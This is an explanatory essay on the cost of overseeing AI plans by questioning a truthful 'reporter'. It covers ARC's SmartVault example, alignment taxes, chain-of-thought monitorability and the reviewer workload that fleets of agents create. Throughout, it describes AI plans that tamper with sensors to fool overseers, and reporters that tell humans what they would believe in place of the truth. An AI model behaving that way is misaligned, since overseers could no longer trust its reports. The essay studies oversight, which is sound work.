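# The cost of reviewing AI actions by asking questions, and whether it survives competition

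## What does it mean to review an AI's actions by asking questions?

Question-based review is a proposed way to oversee an AI system whose plans (sequences of actions proposed together) are too complicated for people to check directly. Before the system carries out a plan, an overseer, who may be a person or a team, asks a part of the system trained to answer such questions about the plan's consequences. The overseer then allows or refuses the plan based on the answers.

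The idea comes from work on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a trained model to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that its ordinary output leaves out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made this the subject of its first technical report in December 2021. ARC described the problem as open and as central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

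### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The building is full of sensors and actuators that, in the right combination, can stop even a sophisticated robbery. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI works them.

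The core of that AI is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next. People look at the predicted footage and judge whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and a search procedure looks for action sequences that this model scores highly. People can follow some of these sequences from start to finish, but many are far beyond their understanding.

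The weak point is the footage, because a plan that keeps the diamond safe can produce the same video as one that swaps it for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera. The search selects for video that looks good, so it does not favor the plan that keeps the diamond safe. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install several independent sensors, but they doubt that this would work against sufficiently complex plans. They regard a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it as dangerous and unstable. Developers could also refuse to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans, but if such systems work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them anyway.

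Their alternative uses information the predictor already has. To predict correctly that a doctored camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the doctoring. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the model, the reporter, which draws on the same inferences about the scene as the predictor and answers questions in ordinary language. The overseer watches the predicted video and asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The true answer is "yes" for the honest plan and "no" for the fake diamond, however good the video looks.

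A truthful "no" is enough to reject the plan. The overseer objects to the outcome, which is easy to grasp, and does not need to learn how the theft works, which might involve physics that no human understands. If the overseer rejects a useful plan by mistake, that plan is lost, but the search for another can continue.

A "yes" is weaker than a "no" because it clears the plan only on the one point the overseer asked about. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal might still injure the night watchman. The overseer can therefore reject a plan after a single question, but has to ask about every outcome they would mind before approving one.

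### Which questions the overseer may ask

Christiano and colleagues address only what they call the narrow version of the problem. A narrow question already means something to the person who asks it, and its right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. An example is whether a thief has stolen the diamond. They set aside borderline cases, such as whether the diamond is still "the same" after someone has replaced its atoms one by one over many years.

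The restriction rules out the question an overseer would most like to ask, which is how good a plan's consequences are. It also means the reporter doesn't have to teach people new concepts, but the reporter must still distinguish the normal explanation of what people see from the abnormal ones. One of their examples is a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If someone has swapped it for an identical one, the reporter may not answer that the chair has been there the whole time, even if the swap used methods beyond human understanding, though it doesn't have to explain those methods.

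Christiano and colleagues argue that narrow questions may be enough because an AI that keeps people safe, and leaves them room to grow wiser, lets them put off the hard questions about what they ultimately want. If it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, they argue, something has already gone wrong. They claim only a "good chance" that narrow questions suffice, and they concede that an advertisement chosen with great skill to change someone's values over five years could pass every one. Their remedy for such manipulation is tentative.

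Restricting an AI to narrow answers keeps them short and readable without special training, but it can also add to the work of review. A reassuring picture can be misleading for many reasons (a failed photodetector, a camera pointed at a moving image, actors in place of the real inhabitants), and an overseer may need to rule out several of them separately.

### A truthful reporter as an assumption

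Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee a truthful reporter. People can train a reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and in those cases two different reporters score equally well. One translates what the predictor has computed. The other gives the answer a human would give after watching the video, so it will report that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a human. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that the problem is solvable in the worst case.

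Some existing tools resemble the reporter. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. One oracle revealed a secret word that the other model had been trained never to say. But these tools are still far from a reliable reporter. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that they are hard to evaluate, since an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text alone. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that people find hard to supervise.

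From here on, we assume that someone has solved this problem and the reporter's answers are true. The review cost is then the computation and human time needed to use the solution, plus the delay or loss of useful actions.

### One review, step by step

If the vault's sensors detect a figure on the roof, the system searches through possible responses, runs the predictor on each, and proposes the best one. The review cost begins only when the system holds that plan back, because a vault without review would do all the earlier work too.

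The reviewer then needs questions to ask. A standing list ("Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", "Is anyone hurt?") takes effort to write once and almost none to reuse, while questions about a particular plan take new thought each time. Christiano and colleagues would rather have machines help find the considerations that matter. They imagine two AI systems debating a choice, each supporting its predictions with questions to the reporter, which would save human time but use more computation.

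The reporter then answers the question. It shares most of its computation with the predictor, and ARC's statement of the problem limits how much more it may use, so a single answer should take little extra computation. The total still grows with the number of plans multiplied by the number of questions about each. Questions from a fixed list can run all at once, but a follow-up question has to wait for the answer that prompted it.

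The overseer then reads the answers and gives a verdict. This step takes most of the human time, unless a model trained to predict the overseer's verdicts does part of the work. It can also delay the plan for longer than the overseer spends on it. If the overseer needs one minute to read the answers but is busy for ten minutes first, the review uses one minute of labour and delays the plan by eleven.

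Refusals multiply both figures. Let *w* be the wait for an overseer, *a* the time for questions and answers, *h* the reading time and *p* the share of plans that the overseer approves. If each new plan has the same chance of approval, the system needs 1/*p* reviews on average to get an approved plan. The average delay is then (*w* + *a* + *h*)/*p*, plus the time the system spends searching for replacements. With the minutes above and half of all plans refused, the delay is at least 22 minutes for two minutes of reading, which may be longer than the figure on the roof needs.

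The last step is to execute the plan. The prediction assumed that the plan would start at a certain moment, so after a long wait the system may have to predict again, which can reopen the review. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the SmartVault is a simplified case, because it takes all its actions at once and only then observes the result. A more realistic system would repeatedly act, observe and plan again. The overseer would then have to review each new plan or approve a range of possible actions in advance.

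### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

Researchers call a safety method competitive if its users lose little speed, capability or money compared with people who don't use it. The comparison is with the unaligned benchmark, which is the system a developer would build with no safety method at all. Christiano and colleagues apply the word to training, where a competitive solution uses only slightly more computation than training the benchmark would.

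*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing its lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Training the reporter affects training competitiveness, while a minute of human reading for every plan affects performance competitiveness. A reporter that costs almost nothing to train could still be useless to a firm whose system has to act every second.

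In one proposal Hubinger analysed, a person assisted by an earlier version of the model inspects the model during training, each time the version it learns to imitate changes. The work this takes grows with the number of inspections in training, whereas the work of question-based review grows with the number of plans, for as long as the system is in use.

Two months before Hubinger, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divided competitiveness differently, into performance, cost and date. Cost covers both building and running a system, and date is how soon it can exist at all. Kokotajlo observed that in a race won by the first powerful system, a project loses if its system is twice as capable and half the price but takes 100 days longer to build. Review mostly slows a system that already exists rather than delaying its creation, and Kokotajlo counts speed as part of performance.

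A related term is the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of making a system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This cost includes developer time, computation and lost performance as well as money. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls an approach competitive if it does not impose too much of an alignment tax.

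Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes measuring the performance part as the percentage of extra computation that the aligned system needs at the time of use to match the unaligned one. If a system must always produce two answers and keep the better, the tax is 100%. For a system that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but by the logic of the first example it should be 30%, because the unaligned system would have produced one of the four anyway.

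The same arithmetic applies to review. If questioning a plan takes a fifth as much computation as producing it, and the overseer questions every plan and approves them all, the tax is 20%. If the overseer refuses half, each approved plan takes an average of two rounds of planning and two of questioning, so the tax is 140%. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

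Machine-learning papers often use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the capability lost at a fixed level of safety, and separately counts the data or computation needed to reach that level. By a test-score measure, a reporter that leaves the predictor unchanged has no tax, even if waiting for the overseer halves the system's useful output. Only the wider sense of the term includes that loss.

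### High and low stakes

A high-stakes action is one that could by itself do serious, irreversible harm. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of bad actions won't do serious harm before people notice and correct them.

The second idea, low stakes, comes from Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), which defines it formally. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the expected value of the outcome, and let *k* be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. Stakes are low when ρ*k*, roughly the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. The goal over *T* decisions is to fall short of an aligned system by no more than a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T*, so that the average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Losing the diamond for good would be a high-stakes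 failure for the vault's owner. Christiano warns, however, that a situation can be unsafe even if each decision is low-stakes, because when people cannot understand what an AI is doing, things can get worse through many small changes, none of which looks alarming.

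## What does a truthful reporter cost to train and run?

Nobody knows what a truthful reporter would cost to train and run, because nobody knows how to build one. ARC has set a budget that any solution must meet. The evidence on whether developers could stay within that budget is indirect, and comes from theory and from experiments on the readable reasoning of current models.

### ARC's budget

In their formal statement of the problem, Christiano and colleagues compare a system that has a reporter to the unaligned benchmark. The system may use only a similar amount of computation to train and a similar amount of time to run. When nobody asks it a question, it must also have a similar loss (a score for how badly a model does its task, which training is meant to lower). When it does answer a question, it must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

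Christiano and colleagues don't quantify "similar", but they add in a footnote that the extra cost would ideally grow more slowly than the cost of the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark costs $100 million to train and the reporter adds $10 million. If the reporter's cost grows with the square root of the benchmark's, a $10 billion benchmark needs a $100 million reporter, and the overhead falls from 10% to 1%. The smaller percentage would matter less to the developer, but leaving out the reporter would now save $100 million instead of $10 million.

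The budget is tight because developers have an incentive to build systems whose plans people cannot understand, as long as the systems work well. Christiano and colleagues want to remove the economic reason to take that risk, so that safety does not depend on slow progress or a coordinated response.

### The cost of explaining everything first

This budget rules out one natural way to train the reporter. AI assistants could speed up "doing science", which is what Christiano and colleagues call all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding, such as forming hypotheses and running experiments. People who understood as much as the SmartVault's predictor could correctly label even its most sophisticated tricks, and the reporter could learn from those labels. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and do as well as their resources allow.

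The predictor learns by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. These adjustments may not match the steps by which people come to understand something, so either process might need far less computation than the other to acquire a given piece of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful AlphaFold might take much less computation than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

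A developer who kept to the budget would then have assistants who understood less than the predictor. The reporter might learn to give the answers of the best-informed person the budget could produce. It would pass every check in training, then miss any tampering that relied on facts that person didn't understand.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is plausible, and they concede that someone might still show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. Their method rejects a proposal if it fails in even one plausible case. A developer with a deadline might judge differently, and Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to make a powerful AI safe at short notice, they would push such assistance as far as possible.

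Even unlimited computation might not produce a truthful reporter. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a discussion thread about ARC's contest for solutions, a reader asked whether ARC considers the problem solved if computation is unlimited. The reply was that improving human understanding would probably still fail, though the counterexamples are stranger and less obvious. Another reply offered no solution that was "merely very computationally expensive" and said that finding one would be major progress. The only fallback offered was to train the model to predict what people would predict instead of what will happen, which sacrifices much of the reason for building a superhuman predictor.

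### Is honesty itself a competitive loss?

Another reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* thought ARC's reasoning also counted against training an honest reporter. ARC had turned down a proposal to make the predictor use human concepts, because a rival who left the predictor alone might get better predictions. But ARC also assumes that a dishonest reporter, which imitates a human's answers, may be simpler and faster than an honest one. Training the system to report honestly would then seem to be a competitive disadvantage too, and the reader asked why ARC accepted this disadvantage but not the other.

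The answer was that the two losses fall on different parts of the system. Changing how the predictor learns could weaken the ability that makes the whole system valuable. The reporter is an addition, and ARC hopes that training it costs perhaps 10% as much as training the predictor. If making the reporter honest doubles its cost, the overhead rises from 10% to 20%, which adds about 9% to the developer's total bill and leaves the predictor as good as before.

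This is a good answer if the 10% is roughly right, but the figure is a guess, and at least one of ARC's own ideas could exceed it. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing any reporter that works equally well with many different predictors, since a reporter that only imitates people would do so. To apply the penalty, the developer has to search for an alternative predictor that fits the reporter. Christiano and colleagues would run this search alongside the main training so that it doesn't have to start over at every step. The developer would still be training two predictors, and a second one of the same size could cost much more than a tenth of what the first does.

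### What better labels can buy

ARC measures its budget in computation, which leaves out the people who label the reporter's training examples. Their work could be expensive, because a dishonest reporter can get a better score than an honest one by copying systematic mistakes in the labels. Christiano and colleagues consider a case in which developers need a billion examples without a single error. They think realistic levels of care could achieve this, but taking such care over every example might cost too much. They would rather use an algorithm to find the few examples that most influence which reporter training produces, then discard those or relabel them more carefully. If 10,000 examples were enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do, but they expect an honest reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases.

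Even perfect labels would not guarantee honesty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), using causal influence diagrams. These graphs show what causes what, what an agent can observe when it makes a decision, and what earns it a reward. They call an agent honest if it reports the value it considers most likely. An "evaluation simulator" instead reports whatever its evaluator would believe, like the dishonest reporter in ARC's account.

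One of their examples is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training data, and every label is right. The agent could learn to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would say, and it would earn the same reward either way. The two policies differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contain no such code.

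The theorem has four main conditions:

- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
- There is at least one situation outside training in which the evaluator would make a mistake.
- The training procedure is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training.

Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes, and that every question is about the value of one variable. The first assumption makes the developers' task easier because it excludes the possibility that the AI thinks in concepts people lack.

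The theorem rules out certainty but gives no probability that training will go wrong. Friedl and colleagues do not discuss cost, but their result affects how a developer should spend money. As long as the evaluator could be fooled somewhere outside training, more labels of the same kind cannot guarantee an honest agent, however carefully people check them. The developer has to pay for something that favors an honest agent over a dishonest one when both score equally well. This could be a penalty on how the reporter computes its answers, as ARC has proposed, or feedback based on the model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. The theorem rules out neither method, but nobody has shown that either works reliably, so their costs are unknown.

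In a companion theorem about labels that contain mistakes, Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent can learn the pattern behind the mistakes, then every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. Christiano and colleagues are less worried, because they expect a training method with a built-in preference for honesty to tolerate a few errors. The two positions are compatible, since the theorem concerns ideal agents that exploit every chance of reward, however rare. Either way, the developer has to pay for careful labels as well as for a training method that favors honesty.

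### The computation behind each answer

Once the reporter is in use, an honest answer may take more computation than a dishonest one. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. They imagine inhabitants who can see only the number of live cells in each large block, and who talk about objects that are really patterns of cells. The predictor keeps track of every cell. To say truthfully whether an object is present, the reporter has to check the whole pattern, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The computation needed to imitate the inhabitants' guesses grows more slowly, so lying takes less computation if the objects are large enough. Christiano and colleagues invented this example to show that such a case is possible, and it doesn't indicate how often a real system would face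 one.

Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to protect people from a powerful AI today, they would train a variety of reporters and treat an action as problematic if any one of them reported tampering. This precaution adds to the cost, since five reporters would each have to answer every question, although they could share the predictor's computation. The overseer would probably also refuse more good plans, because a single false alarm would be enough to reject one.

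Some predictors might also train small models while they work, for example to simulate a particular set of objects quickly. Those models could hold knowledge that the main reporter cannot translate, so the system might have to train a new reporter for each situation. Christiano and colleagues expect this to slow the system only slightly if training a reporter is cheap compared with training the model it reports on. Their expectation again assumes that developers can meet the budget.

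### The monitorability tax

The closest thing to a measurement of what a truthful reporter takes to train and run comes from research on chains of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated, and presents 13 evaluations to measure it. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and final outputs.

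To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computation used in initial training a hundredfold, and ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. It also used more computation per answer, and OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

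OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" to mean the capability lost by choosing the small model. A developer willing to use the extra computation would get slightly better results by having the large model reason for longer. OpenAI describes this loss as small but gives no percentage. It also leaves out the time a user waits for an answer, which could matter more than computation in a system that has to act quickly.

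The experiment has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models did not fit the trend. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, which were also the subjects of the models' later training. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two of its large training runs, but warned that much larger runs might. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other developers can now make similar measurements.

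This tax applies to the wrong part of the system by ARC's standard. The developer makes the system easier to oversee by choosing a different model to do the work, whereas ARC wants to leave the predictor unchanged and add a reporter to it.

OpenAI also tested a method closer to question-based review. After a model had answered, researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with its earlier reasoning still available to it. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned little the first time, and asking repeatedly helped further. The extra computation is needed only when someone wants a closer look. But monitors improved less when they saw the model's reply without the new reasoning behind it, and OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their replies. These preliminary results suggest that a truthful reporter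 would reduce the work of monitoring, because the overseer could rely on a short answer instead of searching through pages of reasoning.

### What the budget leaves out

ARC's conditions limit the overhead of a system that can answer a question, but not the number of questions the overseer asks. If one answer takes 2% as much computation as predicting the outcome of one plan, asking fifty questions about a plan doubles the computation for it.

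The added compute depends on whether the overseer asks questions before or after the system chooses a plan. If the system compares 1,000 plans and the overseer questions only the winner, fifty questions add 0.1% to the compute used for predictions. If the answers help to choose the winner, as they do in the SmartVault, all 1,000 plans may need questioning, which doubles the total compute. But if the overseer questions only the winner, the search may keep proposing plans that look good on camera and fail the first question.

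The conditions also don't limit how much time people spend reading the answers. A reporter could meet every condition and still produce answers faster than any overseer could read.

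## How much reviewing time does a fast system demand?

Even with a truthful reporter, someone has to ask the questions and read the answers. The number of people this takes depends on three quantities:

reviewers needed = actions per hour × questions per action × hours per question

The last quantity is the human time spent choosing a question, reading the answer and judging it. The result is the number of people who must be working at any moment.

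Suppose a firm runs 1,000 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Each agent takes 20 consequential actions an hour, meaning actions that change something outside its own working notes, such as sending an email or editing a shared database. The overseer asks five questions about each action and spends 30 seconds on each. The agents' 20,000 actions an hour lead to 100,000 questions, which take about 833 hours of human time for every hour the agents run.

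The firm therefore needs 833 reviewers working at once without breaks, or five for every six agents. If the agents run day and night and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, the firm has to employ 3,500 reviewers.

These numbers are invented, but they can be combined with a real price for agents' work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration in which nine agents worked on a research problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computation, or about $22.50 an hour. In the example, each hour of an agent's work needs 50 minutes of review, so if reviewers earn $60 an hour, review adds $50 and more than triples the cost. The 10% tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive would pay for only 2.25 minutes of review per hour of the agent's work, which isn't enough to question one of its 20 actions.

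### Why the cost can grow faster than the number of actions

If the number of questions per action and the time per question stay fixed, twice as many actions need twice as many reviewers. But a more capable system is likely to take on harder work as well as more of it. Suppose the 1,000 agents double their pace, and each action becomes complicated enough to need eight questions at 45 seconds each. The reviewing time then grows almost fivefold, and the firm needs 4,000 reviewers at a time.

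A more complicated action takes more questions to review, because it has more possible side effects, and more time per question, because the overseer needs to know more to judge the answer. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check the identities and credit histories of new clients. When a monitoring system flags a possible violation, a reviewer needs expertise in the field to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory.

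Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. One agent's 20 actions in an hour form 190 pairs, and the 20,000 actions of all the agents form about 200 million. Asking one 30-second question about each of those 200 million pairs would take more than 1.6 million hours. Overseers would instead ask about groups of actions, such as whether the day's payments will together empty an account, but they would have to think of which groups might cause harm.

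Reviewing actions in groups can also save time. If an agent's 20 actions belong to one plan, and 15 questions about the plan are enough, the review takes 7.5 minutes instead of 50. The saving lasts only as long as the agent keeps to the plan.

### Waiting for approval

Even with enough reviewers, questioning slows the agents down. In the example, an agent takes three minutes to prepare each action. If it then stops for 2.5 minutes of questions, each action takes 5.5 minutes and the agent completes about 11 an hour instead of 20. The firm could get back to 20,000 actions an hour by running 1,833 agents, with 833 of them waiting at any moment. But extra agents don't speed up a task in which each step depends on the one before. A task of 60 such steps would take 5.5 hours instead of three.

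Five reviewers could each ask one question at the same time and cut the pause to 30 seconds. But each would have to learn what the action was about, and follow-up questions would still have to wait.

The same pause takes up a larger share of a faster agent's time. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds before a person steps in. If 2.5 minutes of questions followed each 45-second stretch, the agent would spend 77% of its time waiting. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A 2.5-minute pause after 45 minutes of work is a small share of the total time, but by then the agent may already have taken dozens of actions that nobody questioned.

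In practice, actions arrive irregularly, and some arrive when every reviewer is busy, which the discussion so far has ignored. In the simplest standard model of a queue, actions arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average. If an average review takes *s* minutes and a lone reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait before a review begins is *s* × *u*/(1 − *u*). The table gives the average wait for a lone reviewer and for ten reviewers who share a queue, with reviews that average 2.5 minutes.

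| Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 minutes | 1 second |
| 80% | 10 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 90% | 22.5 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 95% | 47.5 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 hours | 24 minutes |

When a single reviewer goes from 80% to 90% busy, the work grows by an eighth but the wait more than doubles. An employer who wants fast approvals therefore has to pay reviewers for some idle time.

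A large shared pool of reviewers needs proportionally less spare time than a small one. By the same model, if the 1,000 agents submit 20,000 actions an hour to 834 reviewers, the average wait is between three and four minutes. With 860 reviewers, it falls below two seconds. But pooling works this well only if every reviewer can judge every action. If loan decisions go to one group and software changes to another, the firm has several small queues again. The model also leaves out surges, such as when a server fails and hundreds of agents respond at once.

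With fewer than 833 reviewers, the queue keeps growing. Eight hundred reviewers can finish 19,200 actions an hour, so the backlog grows by 800 an hour, and after eight hours a new action waits 20 minutes. If every agent stops until its action is approved, the backlog can't exceed one action per agent, but the firm loses the time they spend waiting.

### Watching every frame

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried reviewing every action of an agent that was learning to play Atari video games. They wanted the agent to learn without ever making a catastrophic move. Such agents learn by trial and error, so they normally have to make a bad move before they learn to avoid it.

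For each of three games, the researchers chose an outcome to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was letting the paddle get too close to the bottom of the screen. One of them watched every frame for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down, and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. A model trained on these decisions then took over from the human. The agent caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the method cut their rate by a factor of 50 but didn't eliminate them.

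Saunders and colleagues calculated the human time needed to train the replacement model:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took an average of 0.8 seconds to review each observation. The agent attempted a catastrophic action once every 166 observations, and the model needed 120 examples of these attempts, which works out to about 4.4 hours of reviewing.

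The total reviewing time was small because the agent was new to the game and blundered often. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching.

They also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms, and supposed that every fatal fall from a ledge counted as a catastrophe. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and they estimated that a person would need at least a year to oversee it. At 0.8 seconds a frame, this would take about two and a half years without a break. They concluded that their method, as implemented, would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied environments.

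The overseer also could not have stopped watching once the agent mastered Pong. The agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once every 100,000 frames, because continued training made it forget what it had learned about such actions.

Question-based review would be harder in two ways. The researchers' total covers only the period before the trained model takes over, whereas a firm that questions every action has to pay for review as long as its agents run. The judgements in the games were also easy, since the overseer only had to spot an imminent catastrophe and needed no skill at the game. Five questions at 30 seconds each take almost 190 times as long as the overseer's 0.8-second glance. Even with such quick judgements, the researchers had to slow the games down, and they noted that their method can't work for real-world tasks that are inherently fast.

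### Thirty thousand agents

Some firms now run far more than 1,000 agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At the rates in the example, reviewing them would take 25,000 reviewers working at once.

Anthropic also analysed more than 1 billion decisions that its agents made that month, or about 45 per agent per hour if spread evenly over 30,000 agents. Asking five questions about each decision would take about 56,000 reviewers working around the clock, while a 0.8-second glance at each would take about 300. The larger figure is surely too high, because many of these decisions must have been too minor to need five questions. But a growing share of what agents do has effects outside their own notes. Srikumar and Nguyen report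 that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or make financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

Anthropic checks its agents mostly with software. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, which Mint describes as automated. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week. If each took an hour, reviewing them would require little more than one full-time employee.

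Counts of agents and blocked actions don't show whether this much checking is enough. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly from tests of what models can do, may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace as the research accelerates. They propose measurements to track this.

### Where human work limits the output

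Agents have spread furthest in software development, and its records show what happens when AI speeds up one step of a process and people still do the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI use. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers to estimate how much three generations of tools cumulatively increased the number of commits, which are saved changes to code. Autocomplete raised it by 40%, interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

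Commits rose 180%, but the number of projects rose 50% and releases, the versions that developers publish, rose 30%. On four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the gap between code written and software used to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At an elasticity this far below one, a large increase in AI effort can make up for only a small shortage of human effort.

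The abstract doesn't separate code review from the other human work between a commit and a release, so these figures can't show how much of the gap is due to review. They do suggest that reviewing time depends on whether the overseer reviews commits or releases. An overseer who questions every commit would have 180% more to question, compared with only 30% more for one who questions every release, although each release would contain about twice as many commits. Review might not delay a product at all if it happens while the product is already waiting for other human decisions, but if review is the bottleneck, every added question adds to the delay.

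### A company that outgrew its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software firm where review was clearly a bottleneck. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

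To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, relative to other developers at the firm whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is a gain of 46% at the usage levels of April 2026. Some of their other methods gave smaller effects, and one gave an effect indistinguishable from zero. They treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because the firm didn't limit spending on AI tools.

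The growth in reviewers' work doesn't depend on that estimate. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times their early 2025 level, and the company's total was 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. In the formula, actions per hour tripled, and the company cut the human time per action because it couldn't triple the number of reviewers. How well people judge under that load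 is a separate question from how many reviewers a firm needs.

Delay grew too, as the queueing model predicts. He and colleagues measured the time from a pull request's first commit to its merge. The 90th percentile rose to a peak of about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests on which a reviewer had commented, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume. The company's overall figure recovered because more pull requests skipped careful human review. Those that still went through it remained slow.

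AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, and drew about 9% more comments, than the same author's other pull requests of similar size in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision. This is some evidence that review time per item can rise along with the number of items, though the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

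But He and colleagues found no sign that the code got worse. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat, and AI-written pull requests were merged about as often as others. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This counts against reviewing everything. If the company could halve the share of changes that received written human comments without a visible loss of quality, many of those comments may have done little to catch faults. A firm that asked five questions about every action could likewise waste most of its 833 hours.

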